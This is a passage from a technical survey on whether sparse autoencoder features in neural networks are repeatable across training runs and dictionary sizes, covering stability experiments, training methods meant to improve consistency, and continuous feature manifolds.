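The average of p was about 0.75, which is also the share of atoms that should match between any two of the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found a lower share, 42%, on Pythia, but they also required the encoder weights to match.

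Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training set from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As it grew, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly. Too little training can explain some of the latents that are neither stable nor unstable, but probably not most of the unstable ones.

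They also compared types of SAE at the same dictionary size. JumpReLU, one of these types, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent:

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
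| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs were by far the most repeatable, but they reconstructed less accurately. They kept an advantage at similar accuracy, but used more active latents. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explained about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and its stable share was 14 percentage points higher.

Raising k made TopK SAEs less repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a lower k leaves fewer equally good ways to reconstruct an input. This supports a low k only if the repeatable latents are the right ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that when k is too low, latents mix features that occur together, and several runs could well learn the same mixture. Choosing k by seed stability alone might therefore favour latents that mix features.

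### Stability in larger dictionaries

In a separate comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on three language models. The table gives the smallest and largest sizes:

| Network | Layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
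| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

For GPT-2 layer 7 at 16,384 latents, this comparison gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% in the main experiment. Differences of a few points between sizes are therefore weak evidence that size affects stability.

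The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share rose in only five. The largest change is at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable share was still 9.6% at 32,768 latents and then jumped to 46.8%. That jump looks more like a training problem at one setting than a steady effect of size. The results only partly support Paulo and Belrose's view that SAEs diverge as they grow.

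The share of latents that are stable can also give the wrong impression of what a larger dictionary gains. At layer 7 of GPT-2, quadrupling the dictionary raised the number of stable latents from about 7,300 to 28,300. Even in the Pythia case with the jump, it rose from about 8,400 to 20,700. The number of unstable latents also rose substantially. Gerasimov and colleagues did not match latents between sizes, so it is unclear how many of the 7,300 are among the 28,300.

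### What the unstable latents contribute

Relying mostly on unstable latents would be a serious problem for an SAE, so Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by switching off random groups of latents and measuring the damage. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%) and rarely as strongly, so the researchers compensated by switching off four unstable latents for every stable one.

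Even at that ratio, removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing unstable latents also worsened its predictions much less than removing stable ones. The random start therefore mainly affects the parts of the dictionary that least influence the network's output. Small contributions can still be useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled repeatable atoms from many seeds into a new SAE and trained it further, some of those atoms drifted towards less repeatable directions.

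Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Explanations written by a language model describe unstable latents mostly by spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro" or "wr". Stable latents more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

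How often a latent fires only weakly predicts its stability. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were mostly orphans and the most common were mostly shared, but many orphans fired more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs. Lim and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent fires more often than a randomly chosen unstable one. It was 61% for Pythia-70M and about 49%, no better than chance, for GPT-2 Small. They left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, so frequency may matter more among the rarest latents.

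Some common latents in language models apparently depend on the random start, which fits poorly with Peng and colleagues' principle that SAEs learn common features first.

### A control on an untrained network

High stability would mean little if SAEs produced it from any input, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds.

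Scoring automatic explanations of the latents would not have revealed the difference, because many latents from the untrained network scored well. Heap and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2025. A likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on its input words, so a latent can fire on a recognizable set of words without reflecting anything the network has learned.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each gave every SAE its training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes atoms easier to match. The shared order is not enough on its own to make them match, because the control SAEs, trained on an untrained network, had it too and did not agree. But the published figures could still be somewhat higher than they would be if the data order also changed between runs.

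### The same region with different atoms

An atom that doesn't reappear may be an accident of one run. Alternatively, every run may find the same part of the activation space but divide it into atoms differently, for example when two true atoms always occur together.

To look for such regions, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the unstable atoms fill. They used effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those in which the atoms barely vary. The unstable atoms filled about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on the cutoff for p, while equally large samples of stable atoms filled about 620.

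They then checked whether these dimensions were the same in every run. From one SAE, they took the r directions that best capture its unstable atoms. They projected the unstable atoms of another SAE onto those directions and calculated the share of squared length that remained:

‖PX′‖² / ‖X′‖²

The columns of X′ are the second SAE's unstable atoms, and P is the projection. The share was nearly as high as with the second SAE's own r best directions. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable atoms in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

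A region of 450 dimensions is more than half of the space. That many random directions would capture about 59% of any vector's squared length on average, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The stronger evidence is that the most important directions and the classifier both carry over from run to run. Unstable atoms occupy a recognizable part of the space, but this doesn't show that each run merely rotates the same few features.

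The artificial data described earlier, in which 20 of the 100 features lay in one plane, show that such a mechanism can work. Each input was the sum of eight features, each with weight 1. The atoms learned for the 20 planar features seldom matched between seeds, but the regions they spanned overlapped more than expected by chance.

The classical uniqueness theorem offers no protection here, because three atoms in one plane already violate the spark condition. Yet the data still contained information about the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and calculated

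x − x̂ + g

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and g is the contribution of that unstable latent. If the SAE has learned all the other features correctly, this leaves just the true planar feature, plus some error. Grouping the results into clusters and using the cluster centres as atoms brought them substantially closer to the true features.

So in this case the SAE missed features that could be partly recovered from the data. The method is only a diagnostic, since it requires knowing how many planar features there are. Putting the improved atoms back into the SAE and retraining the encoder did not improve reconstruction, so the usual objective did not favor them.

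Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. Such regions could also come from a concept that varies continuously.

### Why atoms with close neighbours recur

If atoms in a shared region can trade places, those with many close neighbours ought to be the least repeatable. Lim and colleagues expected this and found the opposite. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and three values of k. A latent counts as stable if it has a match in both of the other seeds:

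| k | Latents that fired at least 100 times | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Dead latents partly explain the collapse at k = 256. About 69% of latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Lowering the cosine threshold to suit each value of k did not close the gap either. The codes are almost no longer sparse at this setting, because 256 active atoms is half the number of dimensions. k = 256 is also the highest value at which a dictionary could meet the spark condition.

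To measure crowding, Lim and colleagues averaged each atom's cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. At k = 64, a randomly chosen stable atom was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Crowding predicted stability better than the other five statistics they tried, including how strongly a latent fires and how much it improves the reconstruction. Combining all six raised the figure to 87%, and a classifier fitted to Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. Researchers could use such a classifier to flag doubtful latents without training a second SAE.

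The matched atoms seem to be true counterparts, even when they are crowded. A crowded atom could pass the test by luck, because another run is bound to have some atom nearby, but the activations suggest otherwise. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched latents over the same text and found a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest for the most crowded atoms, at 0.95.

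Lim and colleagues prefer the idea that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run represents with many latents, while isolated atoms arise by chance from the random start. The evidence is indirect. Latents that contribute more to the reconstruction were also more stable, which is consistent with both this idea and the masking tests on GPT-2.

Incomplete learning might explain the isolated atoms more simply. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has no close neighbours, so an atom that barely moved during training would be isolated and different in every run. The six statistics also predicted stability best early in training, at 94% after 50 million tokens, when many atoms would still have been near their starting directions. Comparing each learned atom with its starting direction would test this.

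The crowding result is hard to reconcile with the artificial plane, where the unstable features were the 20 crowded into two dimensions. It fits the broader region in GPT-2 better. About 1,600 unstable atoms could spread through 450 dimensions without any two being close, while stable atoms form tight families spread over more of the space. If so, the plane is a poor model of most unstable latents.

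Feature splitting creates families like these, so the narrower atoms in larger SAEs might be repeatable, given the crowding result. But Lim and colleagues kept 16 atoms per dimension in every SAE, so they did not test whether atoms that become crowded because the dictionary grew are as stable as atoms that were already crowded.

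## Training methods that make features more repeatable

Researchers have tried to make SAE features more repeatable by changing the training objective, the encoder, or the atoms an SAE can learn. Some of these methods are meant to keep broad features as the dictionary grows, while others are meant to make runs with different seeds learn similar features.

### Nested dictionaries

The broad latents of a small SAE tend to split or develop gaps in a larger one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian nesting dolls. The loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first m latents:

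Σ ‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + c)‖², summed over several values of m

The values of m can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

The earlier example of words starting with S shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose one of the partial reconstructions includes the parent latent for S but not the child latent for "short". On that word, this reconstruction has a squared error of 2 if the parent doesn't fire, compared with 1 if it does. Over ten occurrences, absorption adds 10 to the error but reduces the L1 penalty by only about 6, before multiplying by λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss at ordinary values of λ. This works only if some value of m separates the parent from the child. With fixed values, some pairs always fall in the same group.

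Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which child features occurred only with their parents. An ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped firing when a child was active, but the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's atoms were close to the true ones, with small overlaps. Nesting may cause such overlaps, because an atom that has to reconstruct the input without the later atoms does so more accurately if it includes part of the features that usually occur with its own. In the example of words starting with S, the best single atom for all 100 words tilts about 6 degrees from the parent's direction towards the child's.

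On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less feature absorption than ordinary SAEs and were better at removing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. Their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other SAEs got worse.

In a Matryoshka SAE, the small dictionary is part of the large one, so its atoms persist by construction. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

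A related method, HierarchicalTopK, nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, it raised the share of latents stable across seeds from 52.2% to 71.6%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

### A fixed order for the latents

Latents within the same Matryoshka group can still swap places without changing the loss. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by treating every latent as its own group. It computes the loss using only the first m latents and averages it over every m, so the most useful latents should come first in every run.

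Order by itself matters little, since shuffling the atoms leaves a dictionary unchanged. The method is more valuable if it also steers training towards better atoms. Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known atoms in 80 dimensions. The first two columns of figures give average cosines after one-to-one matching, and the last gives the rank correlation between learned and true order:

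| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to true atoms | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.12 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.73 |

The TopK dictionaries resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, so agreement between runs does not show that an SAE has recovered the true atoms. The ordered SAEs came much closer to the true atoms, but they also had less than a third of the TopK reconstruction error. The lower error surprised Wang and colleagues, since an added constraint should not improve reconstruction, and it may mean the TopK SAEs were poorly trained. In a smaller experiment with 32 atoms, ordered SAEs recovered the atoms about as well as the strongest alternatives, but with a higher error.

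Wang and colleagues also present a proof that, under the spark condition and with non-negative weights, the best ordered SAE contains exactly the true atoms. The proof seems to fail when atoms occur together. Suppose the first two atoms are perpendicular and sometimes appear in the same input. Tilting the first towards the second by a small angle φ lowers the error of the one-latent reconstruction roughly in proportion to φ, but raises the error of the full reconstruction only in proportion to φ². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total loss, so the true dictionary is not the best solution.

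On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents had a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between seeds. Their early latents were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower. Late latents appear in few of the partial reconstructions, so they get little training.

This can also create false agreement. Wang and colleagues used activations from Pythia-70M to train pairs of ordered SAEs on different text collections from the same starting weights. The average similarity was 0.8, and the order was almost identical. They attribute this to the late latents having barely moved from their starting positions. Training on many values of m also takes more computation.

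### Atoms made from data points

Archetypal SAEs target disagreement between seeds by restricting where atoms can lie. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Averaging over all the activations would be too slow, so they first summarize them as 32,000 cluster centres, c₁, c₂ and so on. A relaxed version adds a small correction eᵢ:

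dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + eᵢ

In a test with 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs was 0.542 for a TopK SAE and 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The explained variance was nearly the same, at 89.5% and 89.3%.

Coherence, the largest cosine between two atoms in the same dictionary, also rose from 0.728 to 0.973, which makes it harder for the codes to be unique. The share of the atoms' total squared length along a single direction rose from about 0.7% to 17%. Fel and colleagues see this concentration as a sign of structure. It also makes unrelated atoms slightly more similar, but not nearly enough to explain a cosine of 0.927.

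A more serious alternative explanation is that the runs may have shared a starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published code, each atom starts exactly at one of the cluster centres. If every run used the same centres, every dictionary started from the same atoms. Training a TopK SAE from those centres would show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint.

Archetypal SAEs may lose more reconstruction accuracy on language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

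The constraint could also exclude the right atoms. Suppose three perpendicular features, a, b and c, occur only in pairs, so the inputs are a + b, a + c and b + c. No weighted average of these inputs points along a alone, because cancelling b and c would require negative weights. Centring the data or allowing larger corrections can avoid the problem.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Comparing atoms misses another kind of instability, because SAEs with identical atoms can still encode the same text differently. To prove this, Nelson and colleagues place two pairs of atoms in the same plane. For example, suppose a dictionary contains

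(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5

The input (3, 3) is three times the first atom plus three times the second, and also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they share no active latent. Two SAEs could contain these same four atoms and consistently use different pairs. A researcher who labelled texts by their active latents would then get different labels from each SAE, even though matching atoms in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 1.

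A unique code requires atoms that can't easily substitute for one another. The restricted isometry property guarantees this but is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version takes pairs of inputs and applies the same limits only to the latents active on either input. These limits must hold for almost every pair.

If two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct almost every input accurately, their atoms and codes approximately agree, apart from order and sign. The theorem also requires varied combinations of latents and sufficiently varied weights. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the assumption about weights after a computer-checked version of the proof exposed an error. The guaranteed agreement becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, but their SAEs had errors of about 0.15 to 0.24 on inputs of length one.

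To encourage the condition during training, they penalize

(1/|S|) · Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different atoms in S, the set of 2k latents that respond most strongly to an input. The penalty is zero if those atoms are perpendicular. It is a local version of the squared-cosine cost that Livezey and colleagues criticized, so it can also fail to separate duplicate atoms.

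### Gains from the identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE combines this penalty with signed weights, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. A second version also uses a stronger encoder, which revises its code over five steps:

new z = AbsTopK(Q · old z + W(x − b))

AbsTopK keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values. The learned matrix Q lets the latents influence one another, much as overlapping atoms compete in Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm.

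They added the changes one at a time and compared runs from different seeds. In the table, code overlap is the number of latents active in both matched codes divided by the number active in either:

| SAE | Pythia-160M error | Atom similarity | Code overlap | DINOv2 error | Atom similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed weights | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
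| Signed, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Signed, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Signed weights improved repeatability the most on Pythia but made reconstruction slightly worse. Some of the improvement may come from how repeatability was measured. If Nelson and colleagues' matching ignores sign, as their reported cosines do, it could pair TopK latents with opposite meanings. These latents would rarely be active together, which would lower the overlap measured for TopK.

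On real activations, the five-step encoder reconstructed best, but its atoms and active latents were less repeatable than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. On artificial data with randomly drawn atoms, it raised code overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle on real activations. Another possibility is that real activations don't fit the sparse model as well as the artificial data do. The five-step encoder adds an estimated 10% to 15% to training time.

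Recomputing the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that picks atoms one by one, separates the dictionary's quality from the encoder's. On Pythia, adding the penalty raised the overlap of these codes from 0.398 to 0.472, even though atom similarity fell slightly. Codes can therefore become more repeatable while the dictionary becomes less so, and researchers need to measure both.

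### Pooling atoms from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combined the results of many runs without changing the training objective. They collected atoms from SAEs trained with different seeds and removed near-duplicates, using a cosine threshold of 0.7. They then estimated how often each remaining atom recurred and used the 16,384 most repeatable ones to initialize a new SAE, which they trained on about 2 million more tokens.

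A modest number of runs supplied enough stable atoms to fill most of the pooled SAE's dictionary. After brief training, the pooled SAE nearly matched the original SAE's explained variance of 0.892. A control SAE that started from the least repeatable atoms did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but substantially worsened reconstruction.

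Pooling requires training several SAEs to get one, and the result is stable partly because pooling selects atoms that recur across runs. A stronger test of stability would compare two pooled SAEs built from separate groups of seeds. Pooling also can't correct an error that every run shares, such as combining two features that often occur together into one atom.

### Agreement on the wrong atoms

A training constraint can make every run produce the same features even if those features don't describe the network. In the extreme case, every run could keep the same random dictionary and train only the encoder. The dictionary would then be perfectly stable across seeds, but its atoms would have no relation to the network. Principal component analysis is a more realistic example. It returns the same directions every time on the same photographs, but misses their localized edges.

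One check that takes few resources is to repeat the untrained-network control with each method. If a constrained SAE were as stable on the untrained network as on the trained one, much of the agreement would probably come from the constraint.

Researchers can test recovery directly on artificial data, where they know the right answer. Fel and colleagues made images by combining four objects from a known set of 9 to 20, then trained dictionaries with one atom per object on an image model's activations. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single latent indicated its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% for TopK to 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects, so TopK was not far above that baseline.

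These artificial tests can still favour a method whose assumptions match the data. Bussmann and colleagues tested nested dictionaries on data with a strict hierarchy, and Wang and colleagues tested ordered dictionaries on data whose features had a definite frequency order. Testing each method on data without the structure it assumes would show whether it imposes that structure anyway.

In a real network, researchers can sometimes compare atoms with directions the network is known to use, such as an image classifier's weight vector for each class. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching atom aligned with each of these vectors. With about 32,000 atoms on a vision transformer, the average alignment was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the best archetypal SAE. Plain cluster centres would be a useful baseline, because the average activation for rabbit images may also point towards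 the rabbit class.

Intervening on a model's activations can distinguish dictionaries that reconstruct them equally well. Suppose a language model represents tense and grammatical number along two perpendicular directions, and later layers use them separately. An SAE might learn those directions or a rotated pair in the same plane. Changing the activation along the true tense direction should affect only tense, while changing it along a rotated direction should affect both tense and number. Researchers would need to specify the effects they expect before looking at the learned features, because a change along almost any direction has some effect.

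The intervention results so far don't show a consistent benefit from repeatability. Nelson and colleagues tested how well switching off latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK scored 0.381, while the three versions with signed weights scored 0.293 to 0.348. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK because its zero weights more clearly mean that a feature is absent. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE also scored slightly lower than a standard one on the same kind of test (0.258 compared with 0.269), although its explanations scored higher on automated interpretability.

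## Continuous quantities and the comparison with visual cortex

Some quantities have no definite list of true atoms for a dictionary to recover. An edge in a photograph can have any angle, position or scale, so a finite dictionary can only sample the range. A larger dictionary can sample it more finely, and it need not keep the smaller dictionary's sample points.

### Resampling a range of angles

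Suppose edges are equally common at every angle from 0 to 180 degrees. Eight evenly spaced atoms lie 22.5 degrees apart, and twelve lie 15 degrees apart. If both sets start at 0, they share four angles (0, 45, 90 and 135), the most any alignment allows. If the twelve atoms start at 5 degrees instead, the two sets share no angles, but the larger dictionary works just as well because no angle is more common than another.

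The new dictionary has one and a half times as many atoms as the old one, so some new atoms cover parts of two old ranges. Feature splitting, by contrast, would only divide each old range.

A cosine test might not detect the change. If a network represents orientation as a circle in a plane, with each degree of orientation covering two degrees of the circle, every old atom is within 15 degrees of a new one. That is a cosine of at least 0.97, so all eight would count as preserved, as in the earlier example of rotated atoms in a plane. But finely striped image atoms can lose their match after a shift of one pixel. The test can therefore rate the same kind of resampling as perfectly stable or completely unstable, depending on how quickly the atoms change direction along the range.

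With more coordinates, the sample points are even less likely to stay in place. Image atoms vary in horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. If the atoms are spread evenly over all four, doubling their number reduces the spacing along each coordinate by only about 16%. Most of the old atoms would have to move to keep the spacing even.

Some orientations are more common than others in real photographs. Olshausen and colleagues found that the ridges in their largest dictionary seemed to sample horizontal and vertical orientations more finely, as expected from photographs taken with the camera upright. Rentzeperis and colleagues also found more atoms at vertical, and those atoms were more sharply tuned. The data therefore influence how densely the atoms cover each part of the range, and may fix the positions of a few, even if the exact positions of the rest are arbitrary.

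### The sparse manifold transform

*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) builds a model of images on this idea. It assigns each Gabor-like atom a point with the four coordinates above. The possible points form a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, and the learned atoms are landmarks on it. An edge usually falls between landmarks, so the code reconstructs it from a cluster of nearby atoms. In the paper's illustration, eight non-zero weights represent only three image components.

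The sparse code by itself does not show which atoms are neighbours. Chen and colleagues work this out from video, in which edges move smoothly. They look for a matrix P that makes the code z follow a nearly straight path from frame to frame:

Pzₜ ≈ ½Pzₜ₋₁ + ½Pzₜ₊₁

Suppose an edge rotates past three atoms, so that their weights go from (1, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, ½, ½) and finally (0, 0, 1). If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the columns of P for these atoms, the condition at the middle frame is

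p₂ = ¼p₁ + ½p₂ + ¼p₃, which simplifies to p₂ = ½(p₁ + p₃)

P therefore places the second atom halfway between the other two, which recovers their order.

Chen and colleagues trained 4,000 atoms on 20×20-pixel video patches, or ten atoms per pixel, and used P to reduce each code to 200 numbers. The codes varied a lot from frame to frame, but the 200 numbers changed smoothly and still allowed a good reconstruction of the video. Atoms that were neighbours under P were more alike in length and orientation than atoms that were neighbours by pixel values.

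This is good evidence that image atoms sample a continuous family, because no matrix could smooth codes that changed erratically as the edges moved. Chen and colleagues did not train a second dictionary to test whether the landmarks move, but they were not relying on exact landmarks. In a demonstration with 300 landmarks on a disc, their method recovered four points only up to small local shifts, and they expected such shifts to make little visible difference in an image.

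### Continuous quantities inside networks

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a well-studied group of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAE latents that closely match these neurons and others that respond at orientations no neuron covers. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a related method that replaces single atoms with blocks of several directions that activate together. One block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle of orientations, while an SAE used a separate atom for each part of it. The block resembles the paired patterns that Olshausen and colleagues learned from film, in which changing a phase moves the stripes.

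Language models also represent some quantities this way. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. They found that the model represents character counts on curved manifolds, and that families of sparse features divide these manifolds into ranges. They compared these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

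In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same arrangement in three smaller models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. It appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the current token. Quantities that required combining information across positions or working out meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. So a quantity with a natural order does not always form a simple curve in the network.

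### Capturing a curve or dividing it up

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how SAEs handle such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model prompts that differed mainly in one quantity and examined the activations at layer 19. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and temperatures a line. When they moved an activation along one of these curves, the model's predictions changed smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. This suggests the model uses the curves.

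They treat each activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ turns it into a vector of activations. Peng and colleagues' postulate is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, with one fixed direction and a variable strength.

An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms can reconstruct all of it and the encoder uses that group throughout. It shatters the manifold if different atoms cover different stretches with almost no overlap. In the remaining case, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, the active atoms overlap heavily but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

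They prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction if some k atoms span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace and the coherence μ is below 1/(2k − 1). This is a rearranged form of the traditional condition for a unique code, except that k counts the dimensions of one manifold instead of all the active atoms. For three dimensions, the limit is 0.2, far below the coherence of 0.728 that Fel and colleagues measured in an ordinary TopK SAE on an image model. The theorem also assumes that an idealized procedure computes the codes, so it offers little assurance about trained SAEs.

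Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known shapes. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, and made each input by summing points on four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate k. When k was too low, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when it was too high, several redundant latents fired at each point.

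On Llama, they trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added atoms well beyond the number of dimensions a manifold occupied. One atom per dimension is a strict standard, because non-negative weights need at least three atoms to cover a circle around the origin in a plane. But the excess was too large for this to explain fully.

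Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges, much like neurons in cortex. When the quantity was the calendar year, though, most of the SAEs learned some latents that tracked the final digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The way people write dates supplies natural landmarks that different SAEs can find, rather than arbitrary sample points.

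Bhalla and colleagues also compared features across SAEs. The atoms agreed only weakly, as did the codes on random text, but the codes agreed strongly on inputs from a single manifold. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry but not the individual features. Some of this agreement is unavoidable because, as they note, any SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately must preserve its shape. The comparison also mixed different types of SAE, so it does not isolate the effect of dictionary size.

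### When one curve uses up the dictionary

If an SAE can always improve by sampling a common curve more finely, it might spend new latents there and neglect rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

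p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature. A discrete feature needs only one latent, and extra ones bring no benefit. If all features are discrete, a dictionary of N latents therefore learns the N most common ones, much as in Peng and colleagues' recovery principle.

Adding atoms along a curve can keep lowering the L1 penalty, but by less each time. On a circle of radius 1, reconstructing a point midway between two atoms that are δ degrees apart takes weights that add up to 1/cos(δ/2). That sum is 1.41 with four evenly spaced atoms, 1.08 with eight and 1.02 with 16.

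Michaud and colleagues assume that Lᵢ(n) falls as n^(−β) and that feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), with features ordered from most to least common. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β well below α, and all the others were discrete. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features in this simulation, so about 97% of its latents went to the manifold.

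It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on artificial manifolds and found that an SAE could use dozens of latents to represent a circle and at least 10,000 for some higher-dimensional spheres. But when the points also varied in strength, with lengths between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. The SAE had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and say this result is probably the strongest argument against the problem.

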